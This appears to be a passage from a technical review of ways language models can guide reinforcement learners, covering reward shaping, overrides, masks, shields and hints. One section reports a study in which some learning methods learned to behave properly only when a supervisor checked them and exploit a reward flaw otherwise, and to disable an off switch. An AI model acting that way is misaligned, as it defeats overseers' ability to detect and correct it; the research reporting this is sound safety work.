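A language model can supply the potentials. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have the model write a list of subgoals for a task, then ask it to rate from 0 to 1 how close the learner is to completing the current one. The potential is this score multiplied by a positive constant c.

Their central proposition, which applies the 1999 theorem to this score, is that shaping with any bounded potential leaves the best policies unchanged, however wrong the scores are. Poor scores could still slow learning. They contrast this with systems in which a language model writes the reward itself, where a mistake can change what the learner ends up doing.

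Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the proposition on a problem with three states. The action "forward" leads from the first state to the second and from there to the third, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The action "stay" gives a reward of -0.1 and returns the learner to the first state. With a gamma of 0.9, the best policy is to go forward twice, which has a value of 0.9. They tried four sets of potentials, the largest of them 10 to 20 times the size of the task's reward, and going forward twice was the best policy with all four.

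### The end of an episode

In one row of the results, every state has a potential of 1. The shaped value should be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 according to the theorem, but the check gave 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the term gammaᵀ Φ(s_T) from the proof, which shrinks to zero in an endless task. This episode ends after two steps, so the term equals 0.9² × 1.

The leftover term did no harm here because it rewards finishing, which was already best. A negative potential at the end can reverse the result. Let P be the potential of the final state. Going forward twice then gains an extra 0.81 × P. A learner that never finishes gains nothing extra, because its leftover term does vanish. Its best option is to go back and forth between the first two states. That costs 0.1 on every second step and is worth −0.09 / (1 − 0.81), or about −0.47. Finishing is worse than this once

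0.9 + 0.81 × P < −0.47

which happens when P is below about −1.70. (Staying in the first state for ever is worth −1. It beats finishing once P is below about −2.35, but it is never the best option, since going back and forth is always better.) The proposition therefore fails for "any bounded potential" unless the designer treats the end of the episode separately.

The usual remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) credits this remedy to a 2017 paper by Grześ. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that shaping takes back each potential on the next step. No step follows a final state, so a nonzero potential there would never be taken back.

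A language model that scores progress from 0 to 1 won't produce a negative potential, but it may well score a finished task near 1. A positive potential that remains when an episode ends makes ending early more attractive. If every ending at the fork kept a potential of P, the bridge would become best once P exceeded about 13.5, because it ends the episode three steps sooner. The software should therefore replace the model's score with zero whenever an episode ends.

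*On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes that stopping an episode after a fixed number of steps leaves a shaping term that depends on the state the policy has reached. The size of this term also depends on the discounting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stopped episodes after 324 steps with a gamma of 0.99, which leaves about 4% of the last potential. With the same gamma, about 37% would remain after 100 steps, the limit in the network defence task.

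### Scores that change from one step to the next

The terms in the proof cancel only if the potential added when the agent enters a state equals the potential subtracted when it leaves. A language model's scores can violate this condition in two ways.

The first arises when the subgoal changes. Hounwanou and colleagues define the shaping reward as

F = gamma × Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

where g is the subgoal that was active before the step. If the learner completes g on arrival in s′, the next step subtracts the potential of s′ under a *new* subgoal. The two terms no longer match, and the learner keeps the difference.

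For example, let the first subgoal at the fork be to get onto the bridge and the second to reach the far side. The model gives the bridge a full score for the first subgoal and zero for the second. Stepping onto the bridge pays 0.9 × c, and the next step takes nothing back. The bridge becomes best once c exceeds about 3.29. So the proposition does not hold as written when subgoals change, even with a final potential of zero. In effect, the learner gets an ordinary bonus for each completed subgoal. The repair is to use the new subgoal g′ on arrival:

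F = gamma × Φ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

This is a true potential over pairs of state and subgoal, so the terms cancel again. The three-state check could not reveal the error because it has no subgoals.

The second way is inconsistency in the model's output. A model queried twice about the same state may return 0.7 on arrival and 0.6 on departure, which leaves the learner with 0.1 × c. Such differences only add noise to the reward if they are random and average to zero, but systematic differences act as a real bonus. This could happen if the prompt on arrival mentioned the action the learner had just taken, and mentioning it tended to raise the model's output.

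The solution is to ask once and use the same answer twice. It rests on a result that Bahrpeyma attributes to Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who let the potential change over time:

F = gamma × Φₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Each potential is indexed by the time at which the learner was in that state, so the arrival term of one step still matches the departure term of the next. Saving the arrival score and subtracting it on the next step satisfies this formula, even if the model would have given the state a different score on a second call. It also needs one call per step instead of two.

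Bahrpeyma points out a problem for off-policy methods that store past steps and learn from them later. If the software recomputes the arrival score with a newer potential but keeps the old departure score, the scores no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the same potential restores the potential-based form for that update, but the learner's reward then changes slightly each time the potential changes.

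### What happens during learning

Even a correct guarantee applies only to the best policies. It does not show that a learner will find one of them, or how long that will take.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One starts with all its values at zero and receives potential-based shaping. The other starts with its values set to Φ(s) and receives no shaping. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates, and if they explore with the epsilon-greedy rule, they also behave the same way. A potential is thus a starting guess about how good each state is. Experience gradually corrects this guess, though a bad one may take a long time to correct. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy.

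Experiments by Khabibullaev and Dandekar show how much the guess affects learning. In one task, the learner had to find the only gap in a line of lava while seeing just the 7 × 7 squares around itself. They compared two potentials with the same guarantee, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest safe route. Final success averaged 93% with the shortest-route potential, 76% without shaping, and 61% with the straight-line potential. On their main measure of learning speed, the straight-line potential was not clearly different from no shaping.

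Accurate scores did not always help either. In an easier task with a 5 × 5 view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping learned. In those three runs, the agent went round in loops. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward their negative potentials give for standing still, but reversing its sign did not solve the problem, and the cause remains unknown.

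Setting the final potential to zero also had a side effect. The potentials were negative far from the goal, so stepping into any final state there, even lava, raised the potential to zero and earned an immediate bonus. Over a whole episode, dying earns no more shaping reward than reaching the goal, but a learner early in training responds mostly to the immediate bonus. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7 × 7 view, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping. Such failures matter far more on a real robot than in a simulator.

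Hounwanou and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method speeds up learning. Their pilot consisted of three runs of 30,000 steps each in a small grid world, where the learner must find a key and open a door. The learner with language-model subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of late episodes, compared with 28.1% for plain PPO. But the researchers had switched shaping off by setting c to zero, because scoring every step on their hardware would have taken weeks, so the pilot did not test the effect of shaping.

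This result also provides little evidence about the subgoals. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and PPO normally needs about 500,000 steps on this task. The learner did not get past its first subgoal in any run. The language model wrote instructions such as turning to face a wall, but the software that checked for completion recognised only phrases such as picking up an object.

Shaping was switched off because a potential needs a score for every state the learner visits. With shaping on, the method would have made roughly 60,000 calls to the model in a run of 30,000 steps. *Ask the Expert* needs far fewer, because a match bonus can be zero wherever the adviser has given no advice. A designer could reduce the number of calls by training a small network to imitate the model's scores, and any fixed network of this kind would satisfy the theorem.

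### Advice about actions

A more basic limitation is that an adviser typically recommends an action, but a potential over states can only reward the state that the action leads to. Two actions that lead to the same state therefore earn the same shaping reward, even if the adviser ranked them differently. In the network defence task, for example, neither Remove nor Analyse dislodges an intruder who has full control of a server. If both actions leave the network in the same state, the potential cannot favour one over the other.

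Wiewiora and two co-authors proposed a remedy in 2003, which is to give potentials to pairs of state and action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* gives the formula as

F = gamma × Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The shaped value of an action is now Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). This shift differs between actions, so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back whenever it compares them.

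Suppose the bridge has a potential of 5 at the fork and every other state-action pair has a potential of 0. The learner's shaped values all start at zero. Adding the potentials back gives 5 for the bridge and 0 for the path, so the learner tries the bridge first, as advised. With experience, the shaped value of the bridge becomes 3.6 − 5 = −1.4. Adding 5 back gives the correct value of 3.6, and the learner switches to the path. If the potential were not added back, the learner would use −1.4 for the bridge and would avoid the recommended action even where it was correct.

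The change in how the learner chooses actions encourages it to follow the advice, while the reward itself penalizes it for doing so. This remedy suits methods such as Q-learning, which compare action values. PPO draws its actions from a policy and has no table of action values to correct, so the remedy doesn't apply to it directly.

Potentials over actions are also awkward to write. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and assigns both state-action pairs a potential of 1. If the first state leads to the second and there is no discounting, the shaping reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no bonus for following the advice.

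They therefore let the expert state the desired bonus R† directly and have the software learn a potential that produces it. The software trains a second set of action values on the *negative* of the bonus. Once these values have settled, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + gamma × Φ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives gamma × Φ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a), so the shaping reward equals the desired bonus on average. This was tested on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for moving right or down. With the bonus added directly, the learner found a loop and got worse with training. With the bonus converted into a potential, it reached the goal sooner than a learner without advice.

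They also argued, mistakenly, that the learner would not need to add anything back as long as the potentials started at zero. If the shaping reward equals R† on average, the learner is maximising the task's reward plus R†, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best for the task. A method that reproduces an arbitrary bonus in full therefore cannot guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

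*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* identifies the error in the proof. The values shift by the current potential, not the initial one, so the learner has to add the current potential back whenever it chooses an action. The paper's experiments used a 2 × 2 grid and advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The original method never settled on the shortest route, even with much more exploration, but the corrected method did. With good advice, however, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. The potentials keep falling during training, so the value added back is lower than the one used earlier in the rewards, and this discourages the recommended actions.

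The paper's own solution, the separate advice values whose weight fades to zero, worked with both good and bad advice, but the best fading speed differed between the two. The weight took 5 episodes to fade in the best run with bad advice and 50 in the best run with good advice, so someone would have to judge the quality of the advice in advance to choose a good speed.

### Bonuses that are repaid later or trimmed to fit

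More recent methods start with any bonus and change it just enough that the best policies stay best. Researchers developed these methods for novelty bonuses, which reward a learner for visiting unfamiliar situations, but the mathematics also applies to a match bonus.

One approach is to give the bonus now and deduct it later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) introduced a version that deducts all the bonuses on the last step of the episode. A later generalisation deducts each one after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. After a delay of D steps, the deduction for a bonus b is b / gammaᴰ, which has the same discounted value as the bonus. With a delay of one step, a bonus of 4.5 on the bridge leads to a deduction of 5 on the next step, exactly as the potential did. This method lets the bonus depend on the action, so advice about actions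 needs no special potential.

The drawback is that the learner soon learns that the bonuses are worth nothing overall. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where a learner gets almost no reward without help. None of them did better than the plain novelty bonus, which can change which behaviour is best.

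Forbes and colleagues instead let the learner keep as much of the bonus as possible without changing which action is best. Their method compares each action's value with that of the best action. It lowers the bonus if a worse action would otherwise match the best one, and raises it if the best action would otherwise fall below another. At the fork, it would leave a one-off bonus of 1 on the bridge unchanged and reduce a bonus of 4 to just under the action gap of 2.961. In Montezuma's Revenge, this method outperformed the plain novelty bonus.

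The exact version of the method requires the true action values, which are unknown at the start of training, so in practice the software uses the learner's own estimates. These are poor early in training, when advice is most useful. If a learner's first crossing succeeded, for example, it would estimate a higher value for the bridge than for the path, and the software would not reduce the bonus until later crossings had lowered that estimate.

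## Executing the recommendation through overrides, masks and shields

Enforcing advice can prevent a mistake that a bonus would only discourage, because the learner is free to ignore a bonus. But enforcement also makes the learner follow the advice when it is wrong.

### Overrides, hard masks and softened masks

An override replaces the learner's choice with the recommendation. At the fork, a permanent override lowers the return by 2.961 on every visit, and the learner never observes the reward on the safe path.

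The designer can choose the size of a bonus but not the size of this loss. If the bridge always collapsed, crossing it would be worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the loss per override would be 15.561. A one-off bonus of 1 would leave the path best in either case.

A *hard mask* removes some actions before the learner draws one. The software sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

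π′(a|s) = π(a|s) / (total probability of the allowed actions) if a is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the policy gives the path a probability of 0.5, the bridge 0.3 and waiting 0.2. A mask that removes waiting raises the path's probability to 0.625 and the bridge's to 0.375, and the learner can still find out which is better. A mask that allows only the bridge has the same effect as an override. An adviser therefore needs to know much less to rule out one bad action than to name the best one.

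A *softened mask* multiplies the probability of every action the adviser did not recommend by a factor between 0 and 1, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. With a factor of 0.1, a learner whose own policy gives the path and the bridge equal probability takes the path on about one visit in 11, which is often enough to learn its reward. Once that policy gives the path a probability of 0.99, the learner takes it on 91% of visits despite the mask, and the average reward lost to the bad advice falls to about 0.27 per visit.

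### The mismatch between chosen and executed actions

PPO learns from a batch of its own recent actions, and an override adds actions that the policy did not choose. Suppose the policy gives the recommended action a probability of 0.001. In 1,000 visits to a state, the policy would choose that action about once, but a permanent override executes it 1,000 times. The update sums the contributions of all actions in the batch, so this action gets about 1,000 times its proper weight.

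Clipping limits the distortion in a single round. With a band of 0.2, PPO has no further incentive to raise an action's probability from 0.001 once it reaches 0.0012. The distortion can still build up over many rounds. If the probability grew by 20% per round, it would pass one half after about 35 rounds.

The software could instead record the true probability of the executed action, which is 1 under a permanent override. The ratio of the policy's probability to the recorded one then starts at 0.001. An action with a positive advantage gets a thousandth of the usual weight, which is correct but teaches the learner very little. An action with a negative advantage has no effect, because the ratio is already below the clipping band and clipping sets its gradient to zero.

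*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by treating the adviser and the learner as one combined policy. Changing the learner's policy cannot change what the adviser does, so the steps the adviser controls drop out of the update. A common remedy is to add a loss term that trains the learner to imitate the adviser on those steps.

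A hard mask avoids the mismatch if the software uses the masked probabilities both to draw the action and to compute the update. But if the mask leaves only one action, that action's probability is always 1, so the learner has nothing to adjust.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists four ways to record a replaced action for training. The table applies them to a visit on which the learner picks the path but the software executes the bridge action instead.

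| Record | Action in the record | Reward in the record | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Path | What the bridge paid | The path is worth 3.6, like the bridge |
| Adaption penalty | Path | What the bridge paid, minus a penalty | The path is worse than the bridge |
| Safe action | Bridge | What the bridge paid | The bridge is worth 3.6; nothing about the path |
| Both | One record for each action | As in the two rows above | The bridge is worth 3.6 and the path is worse |

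The naive record suits on-policy methods such as PPO, because the recorded action came from the policy. The safe-action record suits off-policy methods such as Q-learning. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, penalizing replaced actions improved training, but a verified safety check decided which actions to replace. If a mistaken adviser replaced an action with a worse one, the same penalty would teach the learner to avoid the better action.

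### Which learners take the replacement into account

The choice of algorithm also affects what a learner makes of being overridden. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It is the usual description of a task (states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor) with one addition:

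P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π

Without interference, the probability that the agent executes action a in state s is π(a|s). Under a permanent override, it is 1 for the recommended action. Under a hard mask, it is π(a|s) rescaled over the allowed actions. It can also depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor tests the learner in other states before deciding whether to let it act.

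The comparison covers four learning methods. Three of them update an action value towards the reward plus the discount factor gamma times a value for the next state, and they differ in which next action they use to compute that value.

- *Q-learning* uses the best-looking next action, whether or not the software would allow it.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action from the learner's own policy, ignoring any replacement.
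- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that was really executed.
- *Evolution strategies* keep no action values. They try out variations of the whole policy and favour those with the highest total reward.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learn as if no actions were replaced. Empirical Sarsa accounts for future replacements but not for a replacement of the current action. Evolution strategies account for all replacements.

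Suppose an earlier junction leads either to the fork, one step later, or to a side road worth 5. At the fork, the software nearly always forces the learner onto the bridge, but the learner has taken the path often enough to know its value. With Q-learning, the learner values the route to the fork at 0.9 × 6.561 = 5.905, so it goes there and gets about 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. With empirical Sarsa, it values that route at about 3.24 and takes the side road.

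Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a task with a supervisor. The learner chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses its choice 10% of the time. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward gives 1 and 3. If the learner enters reality, the supervisor first checks what the learner's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the learner's real action with an abort, which gives −3. Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

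| Method | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Behaves properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

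Evolution strategies earned the most by passing the supervisor's test and then exploiting the flaw outside it. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. In another task, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable an off switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left it alone. So a learner that takes overrides into account may find ways around safety measures as well as bad advice.

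Whether a method is on-policy or off-policy does not predict these results, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning. The results do depend on which action the software records for training. If it records the learner's chosen action instead of the executed action, the replacement becomes part of the environment's response, and even Q-learning takes it into account.

The proof that Q-learning can ignore an override requires the learner to experience every action in every state repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt note that epsilon-greedy exploration does not ensure this when software can replace the exploratory action.

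### Deciding when the adviser takes over

Recent systems avoid a permanent override during training by limiting when the adviser acts. The simplest limit is a fixed schedule. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*, Toral and Lazebnik (2025) call their language models tutors, but the tutors' advice is an override. At each step, the software executes the model's action with a probability that falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over 1,000 to 3,000 steps, then stays at 0.1. Training runs last 8,000 to 15,000 steps. In some versions, the software can also reuse stored advice up to three times when the same state returns.

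They tested 54 configurations of three games, three language models and three learning algorithms: DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), PPO, and A2C (an on-policy method without PPO's clipping). They conclude that tutoring generally speeds up learning, but in their results table, 25 of the 40 tutored configurations have a lower average normalised reward over training than the same algorithm without a tutor.

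| Algorithm | Tutored configurations that beat the untutored learner |
|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 16 |
| PPO | 5 of 12 |
| A2C | 1 of 12 |

This pattern fits the mismatch between chosen and executed actions, which is a problem for PPO and A2C but not for DQN. For PPO and A2C, the software still computes a probability for the tutor's action, apparently from the learner's own policy. Even at the final 10% rate, an action that the policy would choose one time in 1,000 enters the batch about 100 times as often as it would under the policy alone.

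The evidence is thin, though. Six of DQN's nine wins came in Snake, where it had the lowest untutored score of any learner. In the other two games, tutoring helped DQN in only 3 of 10 configurations. Each result also rests on just three repetitions.

A schedule does not depend on whether the learner needs help. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning with Selective Vision-Language Model Supervision*, Merler, Bonetta and Magnini (2025) call on the adviser only when the learner is undecided. They measure indecision by the normalised entropy of the learner's action probabilities. At the fork, this is 1 for a learner that picks the path and the bridge equally often, and about 0.08 for one that picks one of them 99% of the time. When the entropy is above a threshold, a random draw decides whether the software executes an action chosen by a vision-language model, whose input includes an image of the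 situation. The draw leaves the learner some room to explore.

The system then treats the model's action as if PPO had chosen it. The mismatch is milder here than with a fixed schedule, because an undecided policy gives every action a reasonable probability. With four equally likely actions, an override makes the recommended one about four times too common in the batch, rather than 1,000 times.

The experiments used FrozenLake, a grid of 64 squares where the learner must reach a gift without falling into a hole. The only reward is 1 for reaching the gift. With guidance, all five training runs reached a near-perfect return. Without it, some runs learned quickly and others stayed near zero. The vision-language model never solved the task alone, so advice can apparently help a learner even if following it at every step would fail.

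Merler and colleagues also report that calls to the model stopped after about 18,000 of the 500,000 steps, which they take as a sign that the learner had become confident. But the software stores each answer and reuses it when the same image appears again. Calls would also stop once the stored answers covered the situations the learner usually met, even if the software were still overriding the learner's actions. A count of executed recommendations would show whether the overrides had stopped too.

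Indecision is also an imperfect sign of error. A learner that crosses the bridge safely a few times may become confident in the wrong action, and the software would then stop requesting advice.

### GuidedSAC and its convergence argument

Ma and colleagues' system, GuidedSAC, uses a language model to help decide when to intervene. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that learns action values from stored past steps and rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. One language model reviews a replay of the learner's latest attempt and decides whether to intervene. A second turns the first model's advice into a short program, which runs without further calls to either model.

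In tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to push a joint, the program adds a correction to the learner's action:

executed action = learner's action + correction

The software stores the executed action, so SAC can learn from it directly. In simple games with a fixed list of actions, the software replaces the learner's choice altogether.

Ma and colleagues prove that the learner converges to the best policy if the combination of learner and program is at least as good as the learner alone in every state. In each round, SAC's improvement step produces a policy at least as good as the combination that collected the data, which by assumption is at least as good as the old policy. The policy's values therefore never fall from one round to the next, and they converge because they are bounded above.

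The theorem depends heavily on this condition. At the fork, a learner that picks the path half the time has a state value of 5.0805, and forcing the bridge lowers it to 3.6, so the theorem does not apply. Ma and colleagues reply that the system can always decline to intervene once the learner is good enough. That is true, but the system relies on a language model's reading of a replay to recognise when the learner has reached that point.

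The algorithm in the proof also differs slightly from the implemented one. The proof defines action values on the assumption that the program will keep intervening, as in Empirical Sarsa. The implemented update draws the next action from the learner's own policy, as in Virtual Sarsa. The implemented version should therefore learn better despite bad interventions, provided that the stored steps include enough of the alternatives.

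The experiments give some support to the method. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and using the engine reduces the reward. Plain SAC learned to keep the car still. SAC with a novelty bonus found the solution after about 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC succeeded right after an intervention from step 50,000 to 53,000 and kept the behaviour afterwards. In further tests, earlier interventions worked better. Very short ones were diluted by the other stored steps, and long ones prevented the learner from finding improvements.

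In Humanoid, where a simulated robot with 17 joints learns to walk, early guidance did not help because the robot could not yet balance. GuidedSAC improved sharply after about 700,000 steps and overtook the other methods. This improvement was not due to the language models alone, because the researchers' prompt already asked for a regular, wave-like motion in both legs before improving anything else.

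GuidedSAC also earned the highest reward in all four simple games. In two of them, the program was optimal from the start, so the learner only had to copy it.

### Advice that stays in control after training

In GuidedSAC, the adviser's role ends when training does. In the building controller described in *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, a language model decides the settings for as long as the system runs. Every five minutes, four controllers, trained beforehand with different algorithms, each propose a setting for a heat pump, and the language model picks one proposal or blends two.

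This is the least risky form of enforcement. The controllers no longer learn, so a mismatch cannot disturb their training. The model can choose only a setting that a trained controller proposed or a value between those settings. If its output is invalid, the system falls back on the PPO controller.

The table gives the average reward per simulated day, over ten days.

| Controller | Picks one proposal | Blends two proposals |
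|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 232.7 | 228.9 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 231.3 | 224.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 208.4 | 216.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 204.5 | 206.4 |
| PPO alone | 221.4 | – |

GPT-4.1 beat PPO, the best single controller, by 5.1%. On matched days, the average difference was 11.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.39 to 18.36. The two small models did worse than PPO alone, so a weak supervisor can make a good controller perform worse.

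It is unclear how much of the gain required a language model. The prompt lists the immediate reward each proposal would bring, which the PPO controller does not use when it acts. A one-line program could pick the proposal with the highest immediate reward, but Demirel and colleagues do not report how well that would do. GPT-4.1 also took about 1.6 seconds per decision, compared with 14 milliseconds for a controller alone. This delay hardly matters for a heat pump but would rule out many faster tasks.

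### Preventing a mistake during training

The best argument for enforcement is that some mistakes must not happen even once. Suppose the learner at the fork is a real robot, and a bridge collapse would destroy it. The designer could penalize a collapse by 1,000, but the learner would receive the penalty only after the robot had fallen. An untrained learner that picks the bridge half the time will lose its first robot after about seven visits to the fork on average.

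Advice given as a bonus for taking the path would make collapses rarer but wouldn't rule them out. A learner that prefers the path may still explore the bridge on 1% of visits, in which case the bridge would collapse about once every 333 visits. A mask that removes the bridge from the learner's options prevents every collapse, starting with the first visit.

Krasowski and colleagues similarly recommend rewards and other soft constraints where unsafe actions do little damage, and hard guarantees where failures would be disastrous, as in driving or work alongside people. However, a guarantee requires a reliable way to tell which actions are unsafe.

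### Shields built from a model of the hazards

A *shield* is a mask or override that software derives from a description of the hazards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) derive shields from a precise rule about what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The model must include everything that could really happen.

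The software treats the problem as a game between the system and the environment, in which the environment may make any move that the model permits, however bad for the system. It finds the situations from which the system can obey the rule for ever, then allows only actions that are certain to lead to another such situation. The shield therefore intervenes before a violation becomes unavoidable. For example, it would make a car heading for a cliff brake while the car can still stop.

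Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The learner controls the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. After each switch, the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds.

The resulting shield prevents the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 93 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow would add 6 litres and bring the level to 99, which is still safe. The shield also opens the valve when the level gets too low. Between these limits, the learner can look for the most efficient way to run the tank.

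A shield can work as a mask, by giving the learner a list of safe actions, or as an override, by replacing an unsafe choice. With an override, the learner can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in the model. It also has to stay in place after training, since a learner whose unsafe choices were always replaced may never have learned to avoid them.

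The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If water could in fact flow in at 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102.

Designers seldom have a complete model, so newer methods estimate the hazards from experience. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses samples to find a range for each transition probability, then requires safety under the worst values in the range. Suppose a designer accepts at most a 35% chance of collapse. After 30 collapses in 100 test crossings, the plausible range is roughly 21% to 39%, so such a shield would still ban the bridge. After 300 collapses in 1,000 crossings, the range would narrow to about 27% to 33%, and the shield could allow crossing. The guarantee holds with high confidence, but it requires collecting the samples first.

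*RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy solely for safety and switches to it when the learner's action looks too risky. If the transition probabilities are known, the method guarantees safety from the start of training. If they are unknown, one version learns to estimate the risk directly from experience, and guarantees that the estimate will eventually converge. The protection *ProSh* (2025) offers during training also depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate. Such estimates are least accurate at the start, when the untrained learner most needs protection.

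### Why a language model's guess is not a shield

A shield requires information about everything that could happen after each action. An adviser that names one safe-looking action doesn't provide this, because its recommendation gives no limit on what might follow.

A safety check must also never approve an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones, which only makes the learner more cautious. A language model can make both kinds of error. If each of its recommendations independently had a 99% chance of being safe, the chance of 100 steps without an unsafe one would be only 37%. Jain and Grossmann checked 30 recommendations and found that 73% matched the best action. Matching the best action is a stricter test than being safe, but this result gives no reason to expect anything close to a guarantee of safety.

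Stating a recommendation as a rule does not make it correct. If a language model wrongly writes that the bridge is safe, a mask built from that statement will enforce the mistake. A person or a program has to check the statement against the real bridge before it can be used in a model.

Where a verified shield exists, the software can use it to check the adviser's recommendations as well as the learner's own choices before executing them. A bad recommendation may then waste time but cannot cause the accident the shield was built to prevent. At the fork, a shield that forbids the bridge would reject the adviser's recommendation on every visit, and the learner would take the path.

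## Advice through observations, loss terms and value estimates

Designers can also show the learner the adviser's recommendation, train its policy to resemble the adviser's, or adjust its estimates of how good each action is. These methods neither reward the learner for agreeing nor dictate its action. They leave the task's own reward unchanged, so experience can in principle correct bad advice, though how quickly and completely it does so depends on the method.

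### Hints in the observation

Jain and Grossmann replace the learner's observation o with

o′ = {o, h, h_avail}

where h is the recommended action and h_avail is the flag that marks whether a recommendation is present. Their adviser, Llama3-70b, gives a hint every five or ten steps. On the other steps, the software fills in a neutral value and sets the flag to 0, so the learner also practises without hints.

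An untrained policy has to learn from rewards what the hint means, for example that choosing action 2 tends to work when the hint is 2. It learns to ignore bad hints in the same way. At the fork, the bridge has a negative advantage even when the hint names it, so PPO lowers the probability of choosing the bridge until the hint has no effect. A reliably wrong hint can even be useful. If an adviser named the worse of two actions 90% of the time, the policy could learn to choose the other one.

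The table gives the final success rates with a hint every five steps. The perfect hints came from BabyAI's own planner.

| Task | No hints | Llama3-70b hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Open a door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object identified by location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, hints cut the training needed for 50% success by a factor of nine, to 120,000 steps. On the hardest task, giving hints every ten steps raised final success only to 18.9%. Most attempts at that task failed even with perfect hints, so the adviser's mistakes were not the only obstacle. Hints that named a subgoal instead of an action did not improve results on the easiest task, even when the subgoals were perfect.

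The plain learner apparently did not receive the instruction text, but the language model did, so hints may have helped partly by indicating which object to fetch. Giving the learner the text without hints did not help on the hardest task (15.9%), perhaps because it would have had to learn to read. But text and hints together reached only 20.4%, well below hints alone. It is odd that extra information would do so much harm, and Jain and Grossmann report no spread between runs, so chance may explain some of these differences. In network defence, Tholl and colleagues cite earlier tests in which hints alone did not noticeably help.

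Frequent hints also require many calls to the language model, up to a million over the 5 million steps of training on the hardest task. Jain and Grossmann do not report how well the trained policy works without hints.

### Two meanings of "soft"

Jain and Grossmann count changes to the reward as hard constraints because such changes give the learner little control over whether to use the advice. The learner receives a bonus for crossing the bridge on every crossing, however much it knows about the bridge, whereas a hint is useful only if it helps the learner earn the task's reward.

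Their definition of a hard constraint also covers changes to the learning objective, such as extra loss terms. *LaGO* (Liu, Huang and Wu, 2026) uses such a loss term but calls it soft, because the policy can still adapt to rewards.

The disagreement arises because the word covers both whether the learner can choose a different action and whether training still aims only at the task's reward. An override takes away the learner's choice. A match bonus or a loss term leaves the choice open but changes the aim of training while it applies. A hint leaves the choice open and doesn't change the aim of training.

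### A teacher in the loss function

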